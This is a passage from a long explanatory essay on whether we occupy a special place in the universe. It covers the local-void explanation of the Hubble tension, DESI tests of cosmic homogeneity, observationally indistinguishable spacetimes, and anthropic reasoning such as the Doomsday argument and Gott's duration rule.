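The preferred voids are only 6 to 15 per cent as large as the one in the original model. Astronomers usually measure the local expansion rate at distances between 100 and 600 megaparsecs, but the outflow from such small voids peaks closer than that. The Gaussian and Maxwell–Boltzmann voids therefore explain only about half of the tension. The exponential void explains nearly all of it, but fits the galaxies' motions worse than the others by a factor of more than a billion.

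However, the catalogue's own detection range is limited. It contains few galaxies beyond about 170 megaparsecs, so it provides little evidence about the outer parts of a void that extends to 300. The result also depends on the assumed overall expansion rate. If that were 75 kilometres per second per megaparsec instead of 67.4, most or all of the evidence for any void would disappear, because the galaxies would be moving at about the expected speeds.

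The same data cast doubt on an earlier argument for the void. In 2023 Watkins and colleagues reported that galaxies within about 350 megaparsecs share an average motion, or bulk flow, about four times as fast as the standard model predicts. Void models seemed to have predicted this, but the researchers who made those predictions had used the wrong definition of bulk flow, and the predicted values should have been three times as large. A void can still match the reported flow if its position and overall motion are adjustable, but this is much weaker support than a successful prediction. Stiskalek and colleagues also found that the data on individual galaxies did not support the flow reported by Watkins and colleagues. A calibration error of only 0.017 magnitudes between parts of the catalogue would create a false flow of about 150 kilometres per second at 290 megaparsecs.

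Supernovae can be observed at greater distances. In *Do the observational data favor a local void?*, Cai, Ding and colleagues (2020) fitted a large supernova sample while varying every part of the void's profile, and concluded that a void alone could not remove the tension. Defenders of the void object that astronomers often calibrate supernova brightness with a model that lacks one, which could bias the comparison.

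### The DESI test of June 2026

In June 2026 Banik, Nájera and Desmond re-examined the BAO evidence and found several faults in the 2025 comparison. It had fixed the standard model's parameters at the values that best fit the microwave background, although small changes within the uncertainties make the model fit the BAO data much better. It had also left out two side effects of the void, which would make the microwave background hotter for a typical observer than for us and the BAO ruler slightly shorter.

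In the new test, the researchers looked for gravitational redshift. Because a void has less matter than its surroundings, light from outside loses a little energy on its way in, as if it were climbing a hill. This should stretch the wavelengths of light from every distant source by the same extra fraction, 0.84 per cent in the original void model. The researchers used only sources well beyond the void, so they could ignore its outflow.

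Combining DESI's measurements with the microwave background, the ages of galaxies and the abundances of light elements gave an extra redshift of −0.1 ± 0.7 per cent. The prediction for a void is about 1.3 standard errors away, so these data allow the void but do not favour it. Adding supernovae tightened the result to −0.04 ± 0.39 per cent, just over two standard errors from the prediction. Using only sources beyond a redshift of 0.5, where ignoring the outflow is safer, weakened the constraint.

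Without the supernovae, the evidence favours the standard model over a void with the predicted redshift by about 2.6 to 1. The earlier factor of 200 in favour of the void came from a different comparison, but losing it still seriously weakens the case for the void. The void's supporters can reply that this test leaves out the nearby region, where the void should have its largest effects.

For now, I think the original void, large enough to explain the whole tension, looks unlikely. It needs new physics, the galaxies' motions favour something much smaller, and the best independent evidence for it has largely failed to hold up. A smaller void that explains part of the tension remains plausible.

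### How far from the centre could we be?

An observer inside a void can seem closer to its centre than they are, like the earlier observer in a finite ball of galaxies. If we were 90 megaparsecs from the centre of a void with uniform density and a radius of 300 megaparsecs, we would see no lopsidedness until our survey reached the nearest edge, 210 megaparsecs away. A real void probably has a gradual edge, so some lopsidedness should appear sooner, but a shallow survey could still miss it.

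The microwave background comes from far beyond the void, so it gives a fixed reference. In a void that explained the Hubble tension, the outflow would grow by about 7 kilometres per second for each megaparsec from the centre. The Milky Way and its neighbours move at about 630 kilometres per second relative to the microwave background. If the outflow caused all of this motion, we would be 90 megaparsecs from the centre. The region within that distance makes up (90/300)³, or 2.7 per cent, of the void's volume, close to the defenders' estimate that about 2 per cent of positions in the void are consistent with our speed. If the void as a whole is moving, its motion could cancel part of the outflow, and we could be further from the centre.

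If we were off-centre, two opposite parts of the microwave sky would also differ slightly in temperature from the directions between them. This difference grows with the square of our distance from the centre. Stiskalek and colleagues calculate that it again limits us to within about 90 megaparsecs of the centre of a void of the original size, but hardly restricts our position in the smaller voids.

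Astronomers disagree about whether the local expansion rate varies with direction, as it could for an off-centre observer. *Updates on dipolar anisotropy in local measurements of the Hubble constant* (2025) finds a significant difference in the rate between opposite sides of the sky, in much the same direction before and after correction for local motions. According to *No evidence for local H0 anisotropy from Tully–Fisher or supernova distances* (2025), local motions or measurement errors are a more plausible explanation for any such signal, but the maps used to subtract those motions could also remove a real difference.

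### Larger voids in place of dark energy

Some cosmologists once proposed much larger voids to explain why the expansion of the universe seems to be accelerating. Astronomers found this apparent acceleration in 1998, and most attributed it to an unknown dark energy. But distant light is old, so we see distant space as it was expanding long ago, and only nearby space as it is expanding now. If space near us expands faster because we live in an enormous void, this could look like an expansion that has sped up with time. In 2009 Scientific American's *In Our Expanding Universe, Earth Is Nothing Special* said this idea would require giving up the Copernican principle, because our galaxy would have to be near the void's centre.

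Galaxy clusters let astronomers test for such a void from a second viewpoint. Hot gas in a cluster scatters some of the microwave background towards us. If the cluster is moving relative to that radiation, the temperature we measure in its direction changes slightly. If we were at the centre of an enormous void, distant clusters on every side would be moving outwards, so the changes would all have the same sign. According to Banik and colleagues, measurements of this effect exclude voids much larger and deeper than the KBC void but still allow one of about its size. Defenders of the KBC void keep dark energy in their model rather than using the void to replace it.

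### Is an unlikely location evidence?

Critics sometimes object that it would be a strange coincidence for us to live near the centre of a giant void. On its own, this objection is only a judgement of prior probability, which depends on how common such voids are. Under standard gravity they should be practically absent. If gravity is stronger on large scales, they might be common and living in one would not be surprising, but this explanation requires a new theory of gravity, which is itself improbable.

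The objection counts as evidence when the void model predicts something about our position that astronomers can check. About 2 per cent of observers in the original void would move as slowly as we do. If half of all observers would move that slowly without a void, our speed favours no void by about 25 to 1. This ratio depends on the assumed half and on treating every position in the void as equally likely. Galaxies are slightly scarcer near the centre of a void, so a central position would be a little less likely if observers were distributed like galaxies.

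The 1,000-to-1 ratio from the earlier thought experiment does not apply to the original void, because the data allow us to be almost a third of the way from its centre to its edge. The ratio fits better for two of the smaller voids that Stiskalek and colleagues fitted, which put us within about a tenth of their size from the centre. The comparison is rough, because these voids have no sharp edge and the analysis considered off-centre positions along only one line. But it suggests that a smaller void needs less new physics, or perhaps none, while two of the three shapes require us to be much closer to the centre, relative to the void's size.

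## What a bounded view can show about the whole

Astronomers can test whether the Milky Way lies in a void by comparing our region with galaxies farther away. They can't make the same kind of comparison for the observable universe as a whole, because no light from outside it has reached us yet.

Light has had about 13.8 billion years to travel since the Big Bang. Space has expanded in the meantime, so the most distant matter whose light could have reached us is now about 46 billion light years away. This limit, the cosmic horizon, is equally far away on every side because light travels at the same speed in every direction. The observable universe is therefore a sphere with us at its centre, whatever the universe as a whole is like.

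Observers elsewhere are at the centres of their own observable universes. If they live in a galaxy 10 billion light years away, about 84 per cent of their observable universe overlaps with ours, and if they are more than 92 billion light years away, none of it does.

Unlike a limit caused by fog or faintness, the horizon doesn't recede when astronomers build a better telescope. It does recede with time, but if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, we will never see anything that is now more than about 62 billion light years away.

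People who ask whether the universe is uniform may be asking any of three questions, each of which requires different evidence: whether the part we can see is uniform, whether that part is typical, or whether any observation could tell us about the rest.

### Why a curved universe can look flat

A small part of a large curved surface looks flat, which is why the Earth's curvature is hard to notice from the ground. On a flat surface, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr. On a sphere of radius R, if surveyors measure r along the surface, the circumference is shorter:

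2πR sin(r/R) ≈ 2πr(1 − r²/6R²).

The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres. If surveyors marked out a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre, its circumference would be 0.03 millimetres shorter than on a flat surface, far too little to measure. With a radius of 100 kilometres, it would be 26 metres shorter. The difference grows with the cube of the circle's radius, so a wider view helps a great deal in detecting the curvature, as it does with the hidden slope in the forest.

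Three-dimensional space can curve in a similar way. Cosmologists describe its curvature with a number, Ωₖ, which is zero if space is flat. The size of Ωₖ is (c/H₀R)², where c is the speed of light, H₀ is the present expansion rate and R is the radius of curvature. The distance c/H₀ is about 14.5 billion light years. Measurements of the microwave background and of galaxies put Ωₖ within about 0.005 of zero, so R is at least 14.5/√0.005, or about 205 billion light years. That is more than four times the distance to the horizon. A circle as wide as the observable universe would then have a circumference less than 1 per cent shorter than it would have in flat space.

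If space is the three-dimensional counterpart of a sphere's surface, its total volume is 2π²R³, where R is the radius of curvature, and this must be at least 400 times the volume we can observe. Better measurements could raise this minimum, but they could never prove that space is exactly flat, because a large enough sphere would fit the same data. The minimum also depends on the assumption that the curvature is the same everywhere, which we cannot confirm from measurements inside the horizon.

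Flat space could also be finite. Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder does not change distances or angles along the paper, but an ant that walks far enough round the cylinder returns to where it started. Space might join up with itself in the same way. If the distance all the way round were more than 92 billion light years, we would not see any part of space twice, and it would look just like infinite space.

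### Is the visible region uniform?

In June 2026 the physicists Francesco Sylos Labini and Marco Galoppo reported in *Nature* that galaxies are spread less uniformly than cosmologists assume. In the first public data from DESI, a galaxy survey in Arizona, they found structures with preferred directions extending up to about a gigaparsec, or 3.3 billion light years, according to *Anisotropic structures identified on a cosmic scale* (2026), a press release from Sylos Labini's institute, CREF.

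Sylos Labini and Galoppo's main sample was a disc-shaped slice of the map containing 36,290 galaxies. They measured the length and direction of the line joining each pair of galaxies. Without large structures, lines of any given length should point about equally in all directions. A long chain of galaxies makes some directions more common. They found that the directions were distributed much more unevenly than in simulations based on the standard cosmological model.

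Other cosmologists were sceptical from the start. The astrophysicist David Spergel told Joseph Howlett, for the article *Fundamental principles of the universe called into question by two physicists* (2026), that such structures would make the variations in the microwave background about a hundred times larger than they are.

Within weeks, *The local galaxy distribution does not violate the cosmological principle* (Sawala, 2026) traced the result to a probable error in the distances. Astronomers can estimate a galaxy's distance from how faint it looks, but the expansion of the universe dims its light further, so this "luminosity distance" is 1 + z times the distance that belongs on the map, where z is the redshift. Cosmologists often measure distances in units of 1/h megaparsecs, where h is the expansion rate divided by 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec. With h = 0.681, one of these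 units is about 1.47 megaparsecs. The original study seems to have treated luminosity distances in megaparsecs as if they were map distances in the larger units.

The combined error multiplies each distance by (1 + z)/h. For the Sloan Great Wall, a huge sheet of galaxies at a redshift z of about 0.08, the factor is 1.08/0.681, or 1.59. Gravity gathers galaxies more strongly on small scales than on large ones, so enlarging an ordinary structure this much on a map makes it look exceptional.

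The error also distorts the map, because the factor grows with distance from us. Along the line of sight, the slice appeared to be 600 units long but was really about 350, so it was stretched by a factor of 1.7. Across the line of sight, the stretch near the middle of the slice was only about 1.6. The error therefore gave pairs of galaxies a preferred direction that depended on the observer's position.

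Sawala also found a problem with the simulations. Sylos Labini and Galoppo had compared the galaxies with simulated dark matter, which clusters less strongly than galaxies do. The simulated dark matter also lacked the distortions that galaxies' own motions produce in redshift maps. These distortions make walls of galaxies that face the observer look sharper. Sawala corrected the distances, used simulated galaxies with realistic motions and applied Sylos Labini and Galoppo's measure of direction. The unevenness in the DESI data then matched the standard model.

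Sylos Labini objected that Sawala's analysis concerned the patchiness of structures rather than their direction, according to Scientific American's *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake*. Sawala answered that the errors affect both, and his paper includes the test of direction. In September Galoppo said that he and Sylos Labini were addressing possible inconsistencies. Their result is evidence against a uniform universe only if they can show that their distances were right.

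### What a uniformity test can miss

*The scale of homogeneity in DESI Data Release 1*, published in October 2026 by Howlett, Giani and colleagues, applies a different test to the same survey. The team drew spheres of increasing size around nearly 5 million galaxies and quasars and counted the neighbours inside. If galaxies are evenly spread, doubling a sphere's radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 2³, or 8. Clustering reduces this factor, because a galaxy has extra neighbours close by. The team treated the distribution as homogeneous once the exponent reached 2.97, when doubling the radius would multiply the number by 7.84. Their samples reached that point at radii between about 450 and 690 million light years.

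The radius differed by up to 10 per cent between the parts of the survey north and south of the Milky Way's plane. Simulated surveys of a homogeneous universe also showed a north-south difference, so the difference does not by itself show that the universe varies between the two directions. DESI collects light through optical fibres, which robots cannot place too close together, so it misses some galaxies in crowded places. When the team removed this limitation from one set of simulations, the difference fell from about 47 million light years to 2 million.

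*Measurements of the Angular Homogeneity Scale from DESI DR1* (2026) examined the angles between galaxies within thin slices of redshift, a method that depends less on a cosmological model. It also found a transition to homogeneity in both parts of the sky.

Howlett's team used artificial universes, however, to demonstrate a weakness in the method of counting neighbours. To allow for galaxies that DESI misses, they compare each count with the count in a catalogue of random points, which thin out with distance from us in the same way as the observed galaxies. The comparison therefore also removes any real change in density with distance from us.

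The team tested the method on artificial universes containing a round clump or a giant void. To an observer at the centre of either, the universe seemed homogeneous. An observer about 1.7 billion light years from the centre had a lopsided view and found that the universe was not homogeneous. In another artificial universe, full of empty bubbles of many sizes, both observers found that matter was unevenly spread. The method can therefore detect many kinds of unevenness, but Howlett and colleagues accept that they "cannot rule out isotropic but inhomogeneous universes". They tried only two observer positions, so it is unclear how close to the centre an observer must be for the test to fail.

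Sylos Labini and Antal (2025), in *Large-Scale Galaxy Correlations from the DESI First Data Release*, had tried to avoid the correction by using only galaxies bright enough for DESI to detect throughout the sample. They found no transition to homogeneity out to what they took to be about 1.9 billion light years. Sawala thinks the distance error began in this earlier work. Howlett's team objected separately that DESI's first data are too patchy for anyone to be sure such a sample is complete.

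Failing to correct for missing galaxies can create a false centre, as fog does in the forest, but the correction can also hide a real one.

### Is the visible region typical?

Howlett's team consider it unlikely that we are at the centre of a clump or void. This is an appeal to the Copernican principle.

In principle, isotropic views from two places would establish homogeneity without that assumption. Suppose that the density of trees depends only on distance from point A, and also only on distance from point B, 1 kilometre away. All places 10 kilometres from A have the same density. Their distances from B range from 9 to 11 kilometres, so the density is the same at every distance from B in that range. Places 11 kilometres from A are between 10 and 12 kilometres from B, which extends the range to 12. Repeating the step with larger and smaller circles shows that the density is the same everywhere.

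Astronomers cannot travel to a distant point B. Galaxy clusters that scatter the microwave background provide some information about how the sky looks from elsewhere, but cosmologists mostly rely on the Copernican principle to infer what they cannot observe.

Beisbart and Jung (2006) argue in *Privileged, Typical, or not even that?* that there is a logical gap between the Copernican principle and the much stronger cosmological principle. They conclude that the usual derivation of the cosmological principle from the Copernican principle and observations is open to challenge, although a different argument can supplement it.

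If 90 per cent of observers saw an isotropic sky and the rest saw a lopsided one, we could see an isotropic sky without being privileged, but the universe would not be homogeneous. Discussing his own result in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *We thought the Universe was the same everywhere* (2026), Galoppo said that a universe with more directional structure need not have a centre or violate the Copernican principle, because observers could see different things without any of them being special.

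In 2000 the philosopher Roberto Torretti objected more broadly that cosmologists choose their models on principle rather than on evidence. In 1917 Einstein assumed that matter is evenly spread and that the universe does not change with time, and he added a term to his equations to make this possible. The recession of the galaxies later disproved the second assumption, but cosmologists kept the first.

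Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, replies that cosmologists do not need the vague claim that our place is not special. He lists four more specific principles that he and the philosopher Chris Smeenk have distinguished:

- **Aristotle's principle:** the laws of physics that we discover locally also apply elsewhere. Astronomers use this when they infer from a distant star's spectrum that it produces energy as the Sun does.
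- **Kant's principle:** what we observe depends on our position and motion, and observers elsewhere may see something different. Astronomers can therefore correct for the Earth's motion.
- **The law of large volumes:** local random processes with the same statistics everywhere determine how matter is arranged, so large enough regions should be alike.
- **No conspiracies:** the universe is not arranged so as to defeat our attempts to understand it.

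The law of large volumes gives the most direct reason to expect homogeneity. If the density of independent patches varied by 50 per cent, the average over 1,000 patches would vary by only about 1.6 per cent. But the law assumes that the statistics are the same everywhere, which is close to assuming homogeneity. Averaging would not remove a steady trend across the universe.

Weatherall defends the principles as rules of method that cosmologists can revise. Nobody could study the universe on very large scales without assuming that our surroundings are representative in some respects. He admits that needing an assumption does not make it true. But if it is false, cosmologists may find out by using it and seeing where its predictions fail. He thinks the success of this practice ultimately justifies the principles.

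This answers Torretti well for the region we can observe, where a failed prediction could expose a mistake. It gives less support to claims about what lies beyond the horizon, where Weatherall agrees that the standard model is much less secure. Beisbart and Jung suggest that the cosmological principle might be crucial to cosmology to the extent that the evidence does not support it.

### Could any observation tell us about the rest?

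If conditions change smoothly, observations inside the horizon give some information about what lies just outside it. A gradual trend that made the universe very different a short way beyond the horizon would normally have begun inside it. But a sudden change just outside would leave no trace, because its gravitational effects cannot reach us faster than light.

Philosophers have shown that the difficulty can remain even if our horizon grows, and *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (Linford, 2026) explains the main results. In general relativity, a spacetime is the whole history of a possible universe. An event's past is all the events from which something slower than light could have reached it. One spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from another if, for every event in the first, there is an event in the second whose past has exactly the same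 geometry. Observers in the first spacetime therefore cannot rule out being in the second, however long they collect data.

David Malament conjectured in 1977 that nearly every spacetime has a counterpart of this kind with a different overall structure, and J. B. Manchak proved it in 2009. The counterpart can share all the original's local properties, which depend only on the geometry immediately around each point. The only exceptions are spacetimes in which some event has all of spacetime in its past.

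Manchak builds the counterpart from copies of the original spacetime. He first chooses a series of observers whose pasts together cover all of it, and makes a copy for each observer. He then joins neighbouring copies through additional copies by making cuts and connecting the edges. The cuts in each chosen observer's copy are outside that observer's past, so each chosen observer has a twin with exactly the same past. Any other observer in the original is in the past of a chosen one, and so has a twin too.

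The twins cannot see the connecting copies, so changes there do not affect what they observe. In 2011 Manchak showed that removing a single point from one of these copies produces a counterpart that is not isotropic. Observers in an isotropic universe therefore cannot prove from their data and local laws that the whole universe is isotropic.

Linford agrees that Manchak's universe is too artificial to be plausible, but argues that there are many other ways to build a counterpart. Even if each is improbable, the chance that at least one is real might not be small. He also builds examples that obey Einstein's equations throughout. One connects an expanding universe to a region where a cloud of dust bursts out of a white hole, the time-reverse of a black hole. Some paths in that region extend infinitely far into the past, so observers in a universe that began with a Big Bang could not tell from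 their data whether everything else began then too.

Linford doubts that we can use induction to infer that the rest of space is like the ordinary regions, the only kind we have seen. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, induction is reliable only for the sorts of properties that appear in laws of nature. Most laws concern local properties, which Manchak's counterparts share with the originals. The philosopher John Norton has also argued that inductions depend on background facts, and that we lack the facts we would need to choose between indistinguishable universes. A biologist who has seen many black ravens can draw on knowledge of how birds inherit their colour, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how whole universes vary.

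The strange universes and the simple one fit an observer's data equally well, just as both ponds fitted the catch of large fish when the net could not hold small ones. This does not make them equally probable, because data that fit both equally well leave the prior odds unchanged. Someone who thinks simpler universes are more probable can still prefer the simple one. Even if it has many rivals, their combined probability may be low, because it depends on how probable each one was to begin with. Observers who disagree about those starting probabilities could share all their data and still disagree about the universe as a whole.

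## Reasoning about one's own position

A longer detection range exposes many apparent centres as false, but one kind would remain however good the instruments were. Observers live in galaxies, and galaxies cluster, so observers usually have more galaxies around them than there would be around a random point in space. Astronomers describe this with the correlation function ξ(r), the average fractional excess of galaxies at distance r from a galaxy. If the mean density of galaxies in the universe is n₀, observers in galaxies find an average density at distance r of

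n₀ × [1 + ξ(r)].

A common approximation is ξ(r) = (5/r)^1.8, with r in units of 1/h megaparsecs, each about 4.8 million light years. At r = 5 this gives ξ = 1, so the density is twice the cosmic mean.

| Distance (1/h megaparsecs) | Density at that distance (cosmic mean = 1) | Average density out to that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
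| 50 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Unlike the walker's map of a foggy forest, this map is correct, because the extra galaxies exist. But they don't show that our position is unusual, because observers in other galaxies would, on average, find the same excess around themselves. Astronomers can confirm this by counting the neighbours of other galaxies on their maps, which is how they measure ξ(r).

In *The ergodicity bias in the observed galaxy distribution*, Pan and Zhang (2010) examined how much this excess distorts surveys. Cosmologists usually assume that an average over a large enough volume equals the average for the universe (the ergodicity assumption), but every survey we make starts from a galaxy, our own. Covering more of the sky does not reduce the excess, because its average is the same in every direction. Surveying to greater distances dilutes it, and leaving out the nearest galaxies removes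 most of it. Pan and Zhang found that the bias is negligible for most modern surveys, although it could matter for some statistics of nearby galaxies. An astronomer might also mistake the excess for a change in the galaxy population over time.

The formula gives only an average, and the Milky Way may differ a good deal from it because it lies on the outskirts of a large cluster. Edwin Hubble's 1926 galaxy counts fitted an even distribution almost perfectly. Pan and Zhang cite the cosmologist James Peebles's view that this close fit was partly accidental, because the counts included a large excess of bright galaxies in and around the Virgo Cluster.

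### Carter's three rules

The observations that observers should expect depend on where they are likely to be. Carter's *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004) compares three rules for assigning probabilities to one's own position before considering the evidence.

Carter's "autocentric principle" puts all the probability on the place where we are. He associates it with the old belief that the Earth has a privileged position at the centre. Someone who follows this principle can infer nothing about the rest of the universe from local observations. The ubiquity principle spreads the probability evenly over all of space and time, so our surroundings should be a fair sample of the whole. Carter's own anthropic principle is a compromise between the two, spreading the probability evenly over all observers comparable to us.

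The ubiquity principle describes our surroundings badly. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (Egan, 2009) gives the density of a typical place in the universe as about 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre, while the density around us is about 1. A random point would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being in such a dense place.

The choice of rule also affects how surprising it would be to find oneself near the middle of a spherical cluster. The earlier figure of 1 in 1,000 follows from the ubiquity principle, while the anthropic principle gives a higher chance if observers live where objects are crowded.

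Carter's main historical example is a dispute between the physicists Paul Dirac and Robert Dicke. Dirac noticed that some enormous numbers in physics are roughly equal, including one that grows as the universe ages. He assumed they are always roughly equal, which would require gravity to weaken as the universe expands. Dicke replied that observers can exist only after stars have made the elements needed for life and before most stars have burned out. The numbers are roughly equal during that period, so observers would notice the match even if gravity never changed. Later measurements supported Dicke.

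Carter also used the anthropic principle to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared after a substantial fraction of the Sun's expected lifetime. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually takes much longer, it never appears on most planets, and where it does appear, it is about equally likely to do so at any time before the star dies, so an arrival around the middle is unsurprising. Our timing therefore favours slow evolution, which implies few civilisations.

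The anthropic principle leaves open how much weight each observer should get. Carter asks whether someone like Dirac should get more weight than a child who dies before learning to count. He thinks such details make no practical difference to the crude applications of the principle so far.

Carter presented his principle as a retreat from the idea that we are typical. Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the Anthropic Cosmological Principles*, argues instead that its weak form, which concerns our location within the universe, is an instance of Copernican reasoning. Copernicus explained some of the apparent motion of the heavens by the motion of the people watching. Taking account of where observers can live similarly corrects for the observer's situation. On Roush's view, a scientific method may have to mention human beings to be objective. This defends the Dicke example well, but correcting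 for where observers can live does not require anyone to treat themselves as a random observer, which is a stronger assumption.

### Two rules about being an observer

Bostrom's third chapter, *Anthropic Principles*, states the stronger assumption as the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in their reference class. SSA does not specify whether that class is all humans, all intelligent beings or some other group. A person using SSA takes their own existence for granted and considers only which observer they are likely to be.

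The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's existence is evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the number of observers the hypothesis implies, on the grounds that a world with more observers had more chances to include that person.

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows the difference between SSA and SIA. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking. The puzzle is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) notes that SSA tends to give the answer one half and SIA one third. SIA gives tails double weight because it involves two wakings.

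The disagreement matters most for questions about how many observers exist. Suppose one theory predicts an average of 0.1 civilisations in the whole universe and another predicts 1,000, and that all civilisations are the same size. The table shows how strongly our existence favours the second theory under three approaches.

| Approach | Ratio in favour of the crowded universe |
|---|---|
| Take our existence as given | 1 to 1 |
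| Count the chance that anyone exists | About 10 to 1 |
| Count the number of observers (SIA) | 10,000 to 1 |

Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, takes the first approach for civilisations in our galaxy. He excludes the case of a galaxy with no civilisations, because nobody could find themselves in one. The probability that a self-aware being finds at least one civilisation is then 1 whatever the average number of civilisations, so we can learn nothing about that number from our own existence.

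Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, take the second. They multiply the probability that a particular person exists, which grows with the number of observers, by the probability of selecting that person from all the observers, which shrinks in proportion. This leaves the probability that the universe contains any observers at all. In the example this is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent, for the sparse universe and almost 100 per cent for the crowded one. Our existence therefore counts against theories on which life would probably never have arisen anywhere, but hardly distinguishes between theories on which it almost certainly would have.

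SIA goes much further and favours a universe crowded with civilisations. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that this seems to conflict with the absence of any sign of them. People who accept SIA would then need some process that limits the number of observers. The paper takes this need as tacit support for its own proposal, a destructive infection that affects civilisations. Using SIA to support an undetected process is risky, because the conflict could equally be a sign that SIA is wrong.

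### The Doomsday argument

The best-known use of SSA is the Doomsday argument, which Carter originated and John Leslie first discussed in print. About 109 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the number of people who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that other evidence makes the larger total nine times as likely.

Under SSA with all humans as the reference class, a person is equally likely to have any place in the order of births. The chance of being roughly the 109-billionth person is therefore 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, which is a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Multiplying this by the starting odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of about 111 to 1 in favour of the small total.

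Under SIA, the odds of the larger total relative to the smaller one first rise by a factor of 1,000, because the larger total contains 1,000 times as many people. Learning one's place in the order then reduces those odds by the same factor, which restores the original probabilities.

| | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 90% |
| SSA alone, after learning one's place in the order | 99.1% | 0.9% |
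| SIA, before learning one's place | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| SSA and SIA, after learning one's place | 10% | 90% |

The cancellation resembles the one that Thomas found in the supervolcano record, but it depends on accepting SIA, which has an awkward consequence. If two theories of physics fit all the data, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, anyone who accepts SIA must favour that theory by a trillion to 1 before anybody does an experiment. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem.

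Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, points out that the Doomsday argument is just as presumptuous in the other direction. Some forecasts of humanity's future imply populations so large that the argument counts against them by more than 10⁴⁰ to 1. Suppose astronomers found evidence of a civilisation that large, with only a one-in-a-billion chance of a hoax or mistake. Someone who applied SSA to all intelligent beings would still have to conclude that the evidence was false, and no realistic observation could change their mind.

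Brewer and colleagues keep the Doomsday shift. In their method, birth rank is one of the details that define a person, so a larger population does not offer more chances for exactly that person to exist. The probability of selecting that person still includes a factor of 1/N, where N is the size of the population. They accept that this will mislead some people, such as those born very early, but argue that any statistical method can mislead people who happen to get unusual data and that this does not make the method wrong.

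Carter also defends the argument. He accuses the physicist Freeman Dyson, who rejected it, of relying on the autocentric principle. If Dyson gives no probability to having been born at any other time, he cannot learn anything about humanity's future from when he was born. Carter objects that this draws an artificial distinction between oneself and other people. But people can reject the Doomsday shift without making this distinction, by giving every person equal weight and also accepting SIA, as in the last row of the table.

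### How long things last

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion without counting people. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) reports that he saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that he had a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's history. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end, a third as long. He therefore gave the Wall a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

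With 95 per cent confidence, the fraction of the total duration that has passed lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At 1/40 the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at 39/40 it is 1/39 as long. Gott applied this to *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that it would last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

The argument holds only if the visit occurs at a random point in the thing's lifetime. Someone who attends the opening night of a play has not come at a random time, and so should not conclude that the play will probably close within days.

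Even when a visitor arrives at a random time, the prediction can be wrong once the visitor knows the age. Suppose a country builds equal numbers of two kinds of wall, which last 10 years and 100 years. A wall found standing at a random time is ten times as likely to be the long-lasting kind, because those walls stand for ten times as long. The visitor then learns that the wall is eight years old. A random visit to a short-lived wall is ten times as likely to find it at that age as a random visit to a long-lasting one, so the two factors cancel, and the wall is equally likely to have 2 years left or 92. Gott's rule would give it only an 8 per cent chance of lasting another 92 years.

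This is the same cancellation as between SIA and SSA, with years in place of people. Caves proves that, for any mixture of lifetimes, knowing the age rules out durations shorter than that age and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Gott's rule is correct on average for random visits, whatever the mixture, if the visitor does not know the age. About 95 per cent of many such visits would fall in the middle 95 per cent of the thing's lifetime. But a visitor who does not know the age cannot use the rule to predict a date.

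Caves describes a captive who wakes to find that a 30-minute timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance that at least 10 minutes remain, but the captive knows that exactly 10 remain. The rule also gives a woman at her fiftieth birthday party a one-in-three chance of living beyond 150.

The rule could hold even for things whose age is known, provided that half the survivors at any age go on to reach twice that age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concludes that the rule is suitable only where nobody can identify a characteristic time scale, such as a human lifespan. He also compares it with a simple alternative, using Gott's 1996 prediction for the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917 and won it again in 2005. The rule gave the team a 10 per cent chance of winning again by 2005, while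 treating all the clubs as equally likely to win each year gave 26 per cent.

Lacki's paper takes its title from a parody of Gott's argument. In the parody, if Copernicus taught us that we are not at the centre, then we should not be in the middle of human history either. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the number of people still to be born is not within about 10 per cent of the 109 billion born so far. This conclusion is as valid as Gott's if our position in history is random, but it allows the future to be empty or endless. Gott's interval, which leaves out the beginning and end of history, is only one of many possible choices. Favouring a short future over a long one requires the factor of 1/N from the Bayesian version.

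### Is there a typical time?

In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, Ćirković and Balbi (2019) object to the idea of a typical time. They argue that typicality has a clear meaning in space, where astronomers can average a property over a volume large enough to smooth out local differences, then compare the local value with that average. According to the cosmological principle, any other large volume would give nearly the same average.

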